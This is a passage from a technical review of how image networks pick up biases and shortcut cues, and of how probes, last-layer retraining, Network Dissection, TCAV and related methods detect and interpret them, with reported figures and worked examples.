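Networks with similar scores can also differ in the cues they use. In *Source Matters*, Juodelyte and colleagues added a misleading cue, such as a small printed tag or slight smoothing, to some positive training images. In the test set, they added it to all the negative images instead. On CT scans with the tag, the AUC of the ImageNet networks fell from 0.84 to 0.02 as the tag became more common in the positive training images, meaning they almost always ranked healthy scans above diseased ones. The AUC of the RadImageNet networks fell to 0.22. With smoothing, the AUC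 fell to 0.01 for the ImageNet networks but only to 0.60 for the RadImageNet networks. When the cue was the patient's gender, in chest X-rays, the difference between the two was smaller, averaging 0.12, but still statistically significant.

On the CT scans, performance fell about as much for networks trained from scratch as for those pretrained on ImageNet. It is therefore more likely that RadImageNet protects networks against these cues than that ImageNet makes them prone to shortcuts. However, when the cue was faint noise in X-rays, networks pretrained on RadImageNet and ImageNet relied on it to a similar extent, perhaps because RadImageNet contains no X-rays.

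In *Exploring connections of spectral analysis and transfer learning in medical imaging*, Lu, Juodelyte and colleagues (2024) edited the source images to investigate why ImageNet networks learn misleading cues more readily than RadImageNet networks. ImageNet networks respond more to fine detail, and this difference largely survived fine-tuning. Noise and smoothing mainly affect fine detail, which could explain why ImageNet networks pick up on them. When the team strengthened the fine detail in RadImageNet and pretrained a new network on the edited images, it learned the misleading cues during fine-tuning, as the ImageNet network had. Removing fine detail from ImageNet made the resulting network about as resistant as the original RadImageNet one. The first edit changed only the images, so it is much stronger evidence than a comparison of ready-made models that the source data affects which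 shortcuts a network later learns. The second is harder to interpret because the team also merged ImageNet's 1,000 classes into three.

After adaptation, a pretrained model can also show a bias that has no obvious counterpart in its pretraining data. In *Transfer Learning Can Introduce Bias*, Salmani and Lewis adapted an ImageNet network to detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Its accuracy varied more by sex and age group than did the accuracy of networks trained from scratch, which were almost as accurate overall.

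### Whether changing fewer weights preserves more bias

Bias may carry over more when adaptation changes fewer weights, which could explain the conflicting results. Correlations were very high with prompting, which changes no weights, and lower with fine-tuning of RoBERTa, which does change them. The planted yellow square also had a stronger effect when only the last layer was retrained. The table compares the results given as correlations.

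| Comparison | What adaptation changed | Same measure before and after? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted language models (Sivakumar and colleagues) | Only the prompt | Yes | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Same models, told the opposite of the stereotypes | Only the prompt | Yes | −0.80 to 0.87 |
| Mistral and Falcon before and after instruction tuning | The model's weights | Yes | 0.98 to 0.99 |
| CLIP with a language model (*From Global to Local*) | A small connecting network | No | 0.61 at most |
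| RoBERTa (Steed and colleagues) | The model's weights | No | 0.43 and 0.59 |

Three of the rows do not fit. In the CLIP systems, both large models stayed frozen, but the correlations were weak. Instruction tuning, which trains a language model to follow requests, changes its weights, but the pattern of occupational bias stayed almost the same. In three of the four prompted models, adding statements such as "all drummers are women" to the prompt reversed the pattern without changing any weights. The fourth, Falcon, had a correlation of 0.87.

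The planted link between age and gender also fits poorly, because it partly survived retraining of every layer on balanced faces. The pretraining method may matter too. According to *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning*, image models pretrained with labels were more likely to keep their biases than models pretrained without labels, whatever the target dataset.

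The correlations in the table follow the third column more closely than the second. Studies that used the same measure before and after adaptation found high correlations, except with prompts that contradicted the stereotypes, while studies that used different measures found lower ones. The CLIP team, for example, compared success at matching captions with the quality of generated captions and answers. A weak correlation between such different measures may arise because they have little in common, even if adaptation did not change the bias. To test whether the adaptation or the change of measure weakens the correlation, researchers could adapt the same models to one task by prompting, by training a connecting network and by full fine-tuning, and measure bias in the same way each time.

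## Small classifiers trained on frozen features

Comparing a model before and after adaptation can show that a bias survived, but not where in the network it lies. To investigate where, researchers can train linear probes on the frozen features of different layers.

The prober runs new labelled images through the network and records one layer's activations, the numbers that its units produce for each image. She trains a linear classifier to predict the labels from these numbers, then measures its accuracy on held-out images. If *h* is the list of activations, the probe computes:

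probabilities = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

Training changes only *W* and *b*. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Their probes predicted the same classes the network was trained on. In an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, probe error was 99% on the raw pixels, 77% halfway through the network and 31% after the last block.

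Later layers cannot contain more information about the image than earlier ones, because each layer computes its output from the one before. But the information becomes easier for a linear classifier to use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion printed as computer code, in which nobody could quickly recognize the lion. Similarly, a probe can miss a cue that is present in the features in a form it cannot use.

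Alain and Bengio pointed out that probes can also predict labels the network never learned. Researchers now use probes to look for particular concepts and to rank vision encoders by ImageNet accuracy, according to *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026).

A probe can be accurate even when the network has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio probed a small handwritten-digit network before training the network itself, and the probes' error rate still fell from 8% to 2% across its random layers. Researchers therefore need an untrained network of the same design for comparison.

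### Shape in networks that answer by texture

Hermann and colleagues used the frozen features of two ImageNet networks to train probes on the pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture. One probe predicted the shape category and another the texture category. The table compares the probes with the networks' own answers. Random guessing among the 16 categories would be right 6.25% of the time.

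| Network and layer probed | Network names shape | Network names texture | Probe reads shape | Probe reads texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, last convolutional layer | 19.3% | 32.1% | 77.9% | 65.6% |
| ResNet-50, before the final pooling | 15.7% | 44.9% | 66.2% | 80.9% |

When either network's answer matched an image's shape or texture, it usually matched the texture, yet both networks' features contained plenty of information about shape. With AlexNet's features, the probe predicted shape more accurately than texture. A network encodes a cue if a probe can predict it from the features, but the network uses the cue only if changing it would change the network's answers.

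The shape figures are probably somewhat too high, because a probe that remembered particular objects would have had an advantage on shape. For testing, the team held out one of the ten objects and one of the three texture photographs in each category. The test sets contained 40% of the pictures, which is the share expected if they included every picture with either a held-out object or a held-out texture. In that case, about three-quarters of the test pictures showed an object the probe had already seen with other textures, while only a sixth reused a texture photograph.

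Some of the shape information also disappears before the network's output layer. Probes predict shape less accurately from AlexNet's later layers, and from ResNet-50's features after pooling, which averages each feature over the whole image and reduces 100,352 numbers to 2,048. ResNet-50's last layer receives only the pooled features, so it could not have used all the shape information that the probe found before pooling.

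### Where and when shape information appears

A network can name a shape category from part of an outline. In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) tested how much of the outline a network encodes. They froze ImageNet networks and trained a small convolutional read-out to mark which pixels belonged to an object, and a separate read-out to name the class of each pixel. The scores below are for a one-layer read-out on ResNet-50. They measure how well the predicted regions overlap with the true ones, where 100 is a perfect match.

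| Features | Object's outline | Class of each pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 44.7 | 4.6 |
| Stage 2 | 52.7 | 6.4 |
| Stage 3 | 59.6 | 10.9 |
| Stage 4 | 70.8 | 33.9 |
| Stage 5 | 70.6 | 50.9 |
| Last stage, random weights | 48.0 | 6.1 |

The classifiers recovered the outline as well from stage 4 as from stage 5, while class information kept increasing. A network can therefore encode where an object's edges are before it encodes what the object is. The stage 1 scores are no better than those from the last stage of an untrained network, so they are not evidence of learning.

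Shape information also appears early in training. An untrained network with a similar read-out had an outline score of 58.0. The trained network scored 77.1 after 10 of 90 passes through ImageNet, and its final score was 79.4. Relative to the untrained baseline, the first ten passes produced about 89% of the improvement.

Islam and colleagues also estimated how many units encode each cue. They repainted the same photograph in two textures and looked for units that responded similarly to both versions, a sign that a unit encodes shape. In the last stage of an ordinary ResNet-50, they attributed 17.0% of units to shape and 33.8% to texture. In a network trained on Geirhos and colleagues' repainted photographs, the figures were 26.2% for shape and 23.3% for texture. The first three stages of the two networks were almost identical. The exact percentages depend on the method, but the comparison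 suggests that training on repainted photographs changed both the later features and the weight that the last layer gave them.

### Replacing the last layer

If a biased network encodes the right cue but gives it too little weight, training a new last layer might correct the bias. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on Waterbirds. They trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on the standard version, in which 95% of the birds appear on the expected background. They then froze the features and trained a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers of each combination of bird and background. Accuracy on the worst combination rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy, weighted by how common each combination was in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

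The networks had evidently already learned features for recognizing birds. Even one trained only on birds against their usual backgrounds reached 94% when the team put the birds on plain grey, though it scored only 38.4% on the worst combination of bird and background. In an appendix, the team reports that this network's scores for a picture were close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. That helps to explain why changing the weights of the bird and background features works so well.

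These networks might have learned to recognize birds from ImageNet, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images with an easy picture, a 0 or a 1, above a harder one. The easy picture always matched the label in training. When the two pictures conflicted, the networks relied on the easy one and scored 0% on the worst combination. A new linear classifier trained on their features could still classify the harder picture accurately if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck. If an easy cue always predicts the label, a network may never learn a much harder one well enough for a new last layer to use.

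Texture bias from ImageNet training seems to depend less on the last layer than background bias on Waterbirds does. Retraining ResNet-50's last layer on the repainted photographs raised its shape-bias score from 21.4% to 34.0%, about a fifth of the gain from training every layer on them, which gave a score of 81.4%. Retraining the last layer also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.0% to 65.1%. The small gain in shape bias fits Islam and colleagues' finding that training on repainted photographs also changes the later features.

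The balance of the new data explains most of the improvement from retraining. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte et al., 2025) varied how common the unusual combinations were in the original training data and in the data for the new last layer. Retraining clearly helped only when the new data were better balanced. Training the whole network on data with the same balance gave similar results, so replacing only the last layer has no particular advantage in removing bias.

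Retraining also cannot separate two cues that activate the same unit. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, used photographs of skin lesions in which coloured patches appeared next to nearly half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. After retraining, the classifier still relied on some units that responded to the lesion when it appeared alone but switched to the patch when there was one. The evidence for these units is a few example images, but the accuracy figures also suggest that the patches still mattered:

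| Photographs | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, with patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

After retraining, the classifier did much better on both kinds of lesion when a patch was present. No real photographs of malignant lesions with patches existed, so Le and colleagues had to paste patches onto the malignant photographs. The improvement may have come from the new last layer learning to distinguish pasted patches from real ones, which would identify malignant lesions without using the appearance of the lesion.

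### When the probe has a bias of its own

A probe can rely more on one cue than another even if the features encode both equally well. Suppose a background feature varies ten times as much as a bird feature, and both predict the training labels. The background feature then needs only a tenth of the weight to change the probe's score by the same amount. Researchers usually penalize the square of each weight to prevent overfitting, so relying on the background incurs a hundredth of the penalty.

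Whitening removes this advantage by transforming the features so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) found that whitening raised a probe's accuracy on the worst combination in Waterbirds by 13.5 points. A probe's reliance on the background may therefore come as much from how the probe was trained as from the network's features. Whitening made no significant difference on a language task, where the misleading cue may not have varied especially much.

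### Control tasks

The main objection to probes is that an accurate one may have learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this with ELMo, an early language model. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. For a control task, they gave every distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these random labels, so a probe could succeed only by recognizing words and memorizing their labels. They define selectivity as:

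selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The real-task scores are almost the same, but the probe with 1,000 hidden units was far better at memorizing, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe scored slightly lower on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% versus 97.2%), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 points). The first layer may make individual words easier to recognize without encoding parts of speech any better.

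*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control rewards pure memorization in a way that real language does not, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but its random label never changes. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that other tests had rated the most selective scored 74.48% on a control task, which would have made it the least selective. Researchers still use selectivity, however, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes it as a way to check probes.

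Some image sets, including the one used by Hermann and colleagues, repeat objects much as text repeats words. A prober could assign each object a random category, train a probe on these categories, and test it on the same objects with new textures. If the probe did well, it could memorize objects, and the original probe's 77.9% for shape would be less impressive. Testing the original probe only on new objects would avoid this problem.

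Shuffling the labels of individual images is a weaker check. It shows how well a probe can score by chance, but it cannot show whether the probe memorizes objects, because it breaks the link between each object and its label.

### Changing a feature to see whether answers change

Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that a network encodes a cue. To test whether the network uses it, a researcher can remove the cue from the activations and let the rest of the network finish its computation. If *u* is a direction of length 1 along which the activations vary with the cue, the edited activations are:

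*h*(edited) = *h* − (*h*·*u*)*u*

Suppose *h* is (3, 4) and the second number measures grass, so *u* is (0, 1) and the edited activations are (3, 0). If the last layer scores "cow" with weights (2, 0), the score is 6 before and after the edit, so the network encodes grass but does not use it to score "cow". With weights (2, 1), the score falls from 10 to 6, so grass contributed 4 of the original 10 points.

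In a real network, an edit can also change answers by damaging other features, so the researcher should compare it with edits of the same size in random directions. If the original edit doesn't change the answers, the network may still use the cue, because it may also encode the cue in other directions.

Islam and colleagues tried a version of this by switching off 300 of the 2,048 units in ResNet-50's last stage. The table shows how well their read-out then classified each pixel.

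| Units switched off | Network trained on ImageNet | Network trained on repainted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.9 | 53.7 |
| 300 most specific to shape | 38.0 | 25.8 |
| 300 most specific to texture | 37.6 | 27.9 |
| 300 linked to neither | 40.0 | 30.1 |

They conclude that the network trained on repainted photographs relies more on its shape units. The evidence is weak, because switching off any of the three groups did nearly as much damage. The starting scores also match those of a one-layer read-out for the ImageNet network and a three-layer read-out for the network trained on repainted photographs, which could explain why the latter lost more. And the experiment measured the read-out's answers, not the networks' own. Switching off the same units while the networks classify conflict pictures would show whether the networks' answers depend on those units.

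### Probes in current chat models

When a chat model misreads a picture, the fault may lie in its vision encoder or its language model. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes probes on the encoders of six such models, including versions of Qwen and LLaVA. The test used 83 pictures on which one of the six, Qwen3-VL, had shown very little sensitivity to visual changes. Linear probes learned to tell altered versions from the originals, and a more flexible probe did hardly any better. The encoders therefore registered changes that had little effect on the model's answers. However, detecting a change may be easier than reading the detail needed to answer a question about the picture.

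A low probe score is harder to interpret. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) probed 14 frozen encoders, ten of them from the chat models under test, and compared the scores with scores from 1,000 random shufflings of the labels. The paper warns that a score near the shuffled level does not prove that the information is absent. The probes were trained on features averaged over all the patches of an image, which discards much of the information about where things are. A language model that receives the patches separately might still be able to use that information.

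*Line of Sight* (2025) uses linear probes to look for image content inside LLaVA-NeXT's language model, and interventions to trace how that content reaches the text.

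## Labelled concept images used to name neurons and directions

A linear probe tests whether a layer encodes one cue that the researcher has already chosen. Other methods name a network's neurons, or the directions in its activations, using a concept dataset, which is a collection of images labelled with many human concepts such as "grass" or "striped". Papers usually call this a "probe dataset". The names could expose a bias. For example, if a neuron that raises the score for "cow" responds to grass, the network is probably using the background. But the names depend on the concept images as well as the network.

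### Naming a neuron by overlap

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, merged several labelled collections into one, Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of its labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept. A neuron in a convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position in an image, so its output is a coarse map of where it is active. Naming a neuron takes four steps:

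1. Record the neuron's map for every image in the concept dataset.
2. Find the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image and mark the region above that level.
4. Compare the marked regions with the regions that people labelled for each concept.

The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), with areas added up over all the images:

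IoU = (area inside both regions) / (area inside either region)

The neuron is named after the highest-scoring concept if the score is above 0.04. This cut-off is stricter than it looks because every neuron is active over only about 0.5% of the total area, which limits its possible score. If horses cover 2% of the area, a neuron that responds only to horses can score at most 0.5/2 = 0.25.

Bau and colleagues asked people to check the names given to neurons in an AlexNet trained on scenes. In the last convolutional layer, people thought 71% of the names fitted, compared with 91% of names written by other people. The gap was wider in the first layer, at 37% compared with 82%, partly because Broden has few labels for simple patterns.

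The team also replaced the last layer's neurons with random mixtures of them, using a rotation that keeps all the information. The number of distinct concepts with a matching neuron fell by 80%. Single neurons therefore match human concepts much more often than random mixtures do, although a network can still spread a cue over many neurons.

### Finding a direction for a concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, use "testing with concept activation vectors" (TCAV) to look for concepts in combinations of neurons. The researcher collects a set of images of a concept, such as striped things, and a set of random images, then trains a linear probe on one layer's activations to tell the two sets apart. The direction perpendicular to the probe's boundary, scaled to length 1, represents the concept.

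The next step is to measure how the network's score for a class changes when the activations move slightly in that direction. If *a* is the list of activations for an image, *h*ₖ the score for class *k* and *v* the concept's direction, the sensitivity is:

*S* = ∇*h*ₖ(*a*) · *v*

For example, if the gradient ∇*h*ₖ is (2, −1) and *v* is (0.6, 0.8), then *S* = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so moving towards the concept raises the class score. The TCAV score summarizes a whole class:

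TCAV score = (images of class *k* with *S* > 0) / (all images of class *k*)

If *S* is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.8. The size of *S* doesn't affect the score, so tiny effects count as much as large ones. In the layer just before the output, the gradient is usually the same for every image, in which case the score can only be 0 or 1.

Even two random sets of images will produce a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) finds that a modest number of random images, spread over several independent runs, is enough for stable scores.

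Unlike a probe, TCAV tests whether the class score responds to the concept. To check the method against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with printed captions, and varied how often the captions were wrong. They used each network's accuracy on photographs without captions to measure how much it relied on the picture, and the TCAV scores closely matched these results. Fifty people tried to judge this reliance from saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, and were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

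In two ImageNet networks, TCAV linked stripes to zebras, red to fire engines, "female" to aprons, and a particular race to ping-pong balls. The last two links suggest social biases, but photographs of women may also share hairstyles or clothing, and the "female" direction could represent those instead.

### One network with two sets of names

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested how much the choice of concept images matters. They explained a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, using two parts of Broden, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). The two differ in content. For example, Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

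About half of the 123 neurons received very different names from the two datasets. The main text gives the number as 60, and the supplement, which lists them all, gives 69. The table shows some examples, with IoU scores in brackets.

| Neuron | Name from ADE20k | Name from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.08) | potted plant (0.19) |
| 435 | runway (0.07) | airplane (0.19) |
| 185 | chair (0.08) | horse (0.15) |
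| 239 | pool table (0.07) | horse (0.17) |
| 257 | tent (0.04) | bus (0.28) |
| 384 | washer (0.04) | bicycle (0.20) |

A neuron might respond to both horses and pool tables and be named after whichever is more common in the dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested for this by scoring the 69 neurons for both names on each dataset. Only seven passed the cut-off for both names on the same dataset, and the team concluded that neurons with several meanings did not explain the differing names.

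The check is weak if one dataset has few examples of a concept. The neuron's active region covers 0.5% of the area, so a concept that covers less than 0.02% cannot score above 0.04, however strongly the neuron responds to it. The two datasets also use different words for some concepts. Using Pascal's labels, 13 of the 69 neurons were named "bus" or "airplane", and all 13 scored exactly zero for that name on ADE20k, probably because ADE20k's labels are "autobus" and "plane".

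The team also found TCAV directions for 32 concepts that were reasonably common in both datasets. The directions separated their concepts well, with an average AUC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. But the two datasets gave very different directions for the same concept. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, averaged only about 0.08 (0.078 in the main text and 0.087 in the results table). The highest was 0.267, for ceilings. Two random directions in this network's 512-feature space typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero.

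Two directions can separate a concept equally well and still be very different. If two features almost always rise and fall together, a classifier can use either one, so the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) work equally well even though their cosine similarity is 0. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the classifier and not from the datasets. Comparing directions learned from separate halves of ADE20k would show how much, but Ramaswamy and colleagues don't report doing this.

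Explanations of whole classes also changed with the dataset. The team predicted the network's answers from the list of concepts in each image. With ADE20k, the most important concepts for a hockey arena were a grandstand, a goal, an ice rink and a scoreboard. With Pascal, they were a plaything and a road.

Other results in the paper cast doubt on such explanations even when the concept images are suitable. Many concepts were harder for a linear classifier to learn than the scenes they were meant to explain. The main concepts for "bathroom" were toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself, so the network may not recognize a bathroom by first recognizing these objects. People also had trouble with long lists of concepts, spotting 72% of those present in an image when they had 8 to look for but only 57% when they had 32.

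### How the frequency of a concept changes the result

Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. Suppose a neuron responds most strongly to dogs and less strongly to cushions. If a dog fills a fifth of any picture it appears in, dogs cover 2.4% of the total image area in Pascal and 0.1% in ADE20k.

In Pascal, the neuron's active region, which is 0.5% of the area, can lie entirely on dogs:

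IoU for "dog" = 0.5 / 2.4 = 0.21

ADE20k has too few dogs to fill the active region. The activation level in step 2 therefore drops until the neuron is active on other things as well. Say that 0.1% of the area is dogs, 0.2% is cushions and 0.2% is a mixture of other things, and that cushions cover 0.5% of the dataset:

IoU for "dog" = 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.20

IoU for "cushion" = 0.2 / (0.5 + 0.5 − 0.2) = 0.25

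The neuron is now called "cushion", although the network hasn't changed.

Frequency can also affect directions. Ramaswamy and colleagues used 60% of each dataset for training, which would give a classifier about 730 dog pictures from Pascal and 60 from ADE20k. With only 60 examples, the direction may reflect something else the pictures share, such as a sofa. The direction also depends on the images without dogs. Pascal includes cats, horses and sheep, so the classifier has to separate dogs from other animals. If other animals are as rare in ADE20k as dogs are, a direction for fur would be good enough there.

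Frequency cannot explain all of the disagreement. Dogs were not among the 32 concepts, but chairs were, and they appear at similar rates in both datasets (16.7% of ADE20k's images and 13.5% of Pascal's). The two directions for "chair" still had a similarity of only 0.034, perhaps because the two datasets show chairs in different surroundings.

One way to check a neuron's name is to test whether new images of the named concept activate the neuron. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) did this with pictures from Google Images and accepted a name if at least 80% of them activated the neuron. With names from the SUN2012 dataset, 32 of 64 neurons passed. One of them, named "snowy mountain", was active for 95% of pictures of snowy mountains but also for 53% of other pictures, so a name can pass this test without describing everything the neuron responds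 to.

### Whether concept images should resemble the training data

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using concept images that resemble the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they reset the network's last layer and trained it on each concept dataset to reproduce the original network's predictions. The retrained network matched 75.7% of the original predictions on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal, so ADE20k seems closer to the training data, Places365.

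This advice is sensible for describing how a network normally behaves, since a neuron's response to horses matters little if horses rarely appear in the network's inputs. But images that resemble the training data also repeat its correlations, which is a problem in a test for bias. If most pictures of grass contain cows, the direction for grass will partly be a direction for cows. TCAV could then indicate that the score for "cow" is sensitive to grass, even if the network does not use the background.

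Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this error in *Explaining Explainability*, using computer-generated pictures of coloured and textured shapes. They first trained a network on pictures in which any shape could be any colour. For the class "striped triangles", only stripes and triangles consistently had high TCAV scores. When they trained another network on pictures in which only triangles could be red, red also got a high score. This network recognized all 2,374 striped triangles in its test set, so the colour was probably unnecessary, though red could still have added a little to the class score.

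A classifier can have this problem even when its accuracy is high. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained classifiers for 148 concepts on an ImageNet network's activations. For each concept, such as "horse", they collected pictures without horses that the classifier had mistaken for horses, then trained a second classifier to pick out pictures like those. The second classifiers averaged 74% accuracy at detecting the original concepts, despite being trained without correct examples of them, against 81% for the first. The directions of the two classifiers for each concept had an average similarity of 0.62. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues attribute this mainly to misleading correlations. Some of the similarity was inevitable, because the second classifier was trained on the first one's mistakes, and a cow mistaken for a horse shares real features with horses.

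Accuracy is also a poor guide to the effect of removing a direction from the activations. In one *SwordBench* test, two methods of finding directions for facial attributes both had an average AUC of 0.83. Removing a direction should not affect results for faces without the attribute, but on those faces it changed a classifier's accuracy at identifying men by an average of 15.3 points with one method and 0.6 with the other.

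A researcher can make concept images resemble the training photographs, as advised, without copying their correlations. To test for background bias, the concept images could match the training photographs in camera, lighting and object size, but show grass equally often with and without cows. The researcher would still need unusual pictures, such as cows on sand, to test whether the network's answers depend on the grass.

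### Directions that depend on where the concept appears

In a convolutional layer, a TCAV direction can have a separate weight for each neuron at each position, so it may represent "stripes on the left" rather than stripes in general. Nicolson and colleagues tested this by collecting concept images with stripes on only one side. The largest weights in the resulting directions were on the same side as the stripes. For a network trained to recognize striped triangles on the left, stripes on the left had high TCAV scores, while the scores for stripes on the right were often no different from those for random directions.

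A concept direction can depend on where the concept appears in the image. This is useful for testing whether a network is sensitive to position, but it can also happen by accident. In skin photographs, the direction for "dark borders" mostly represented the top edge. Flipping the concept images at random made the classifier more accurate, although its weights stayed uneven. Grass has a similar problem because it is usually at the bottom of a photograph. A direction learned from such pictures might miss a network's response to a grassy hillside behind an animal.

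TCAV scores also depend on the layer tested. On the skin photographs, the scores suggested that a ruler next to the lesion made a melanoma diagnosis more likely when measured in one layer and less likely when measured in another, although the classifiers for the two layers were almost equally accurate. For an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, in 14% of the combinations of class and concept, at least a quarter of the layers showed an effect in the opposite direction from the rest. Nicolson and colleagues therefore recommend testing several layers.

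### Finding biases without concept labels

Some newer methods don't need labelled concept images. CLIP-Dissect, which *From Colors to Classes* (2025) applies to vision transformers, needs only a set of images and a list of words. It uses CLIP to find the word that best fits the images that most activate a neuron. The choice of images can still affect a neuron's name.

Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, look for biases in the training dataset itself. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites CLIP's features as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. If *z* is the list of features for one patch of an image, the autoencoder computes:

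*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*z*)

reconstruction of *z* = *W*₂*f*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training keeps the reconstruction close to *z* while penalizing the total size of the numbers in *f*. As a result, only a few numbers in *f* are nonzero for each patch, and each number tends to represent one recurring pattern, such as sand or a turtle's shell. A language model describes these patterns for human readers, but the rest of the method does not use its descriptions.

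For each class, ConceptScope then hides the part of the image where a pattern appears and uses CLIP to measure how much worse the image matches the class name. It also measures how well that part matches on its own. Patterns that matter most to the match, such as the shell, count as part of the object, and the others count as context. A context pattern is a possible bias if its average strength in the class is more than one standard deviation above the mean for all context patterns.

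Choi and Lim tested whether ConceptScope could recover known biases by checking how many of the ten images it ranked highest for each bias contained the misleading attribute. ConceptScope scored 100% on Waterbirds and the CelebA portraits, but so did an earlier method, FACTS. The results on NICO++, a harder dataset with several kinds of background, are more informative. ConceptScope scored 73% to 74% on the three versions of NICO++, compared with 60% to 67% for the best earlier method.

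It also found associations that nobody had labelled. In ImageNet, about 75% of the photographs of leatherback turtles show a beach and 15% show the turtle underwater. Choi and Lim sorted ImageNet's validation photographs by how strongly they showed the object and the suspected bias, and tested 34 ImageNet models. Accuracy was highest when both were strong, followed by when only the object was strong, then when only the bias was strong, and was lowest when both were weak. This is consistent with the models using the context, but the photographs may also differ in other ways, such as how much of the animal is visible.

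ConceptScope can only find patterns that CLIP's features represent, and it was less accurate for textures and facial expressions than for objects. It could also miss some of the strongest background biases if CLIP shares them. For example, if CLIP relies on the beach to recognize a turtle, hiding the beach will greatly weaken the image's match with "turtle", and ConceptScope may count the beach as part of the turtle.
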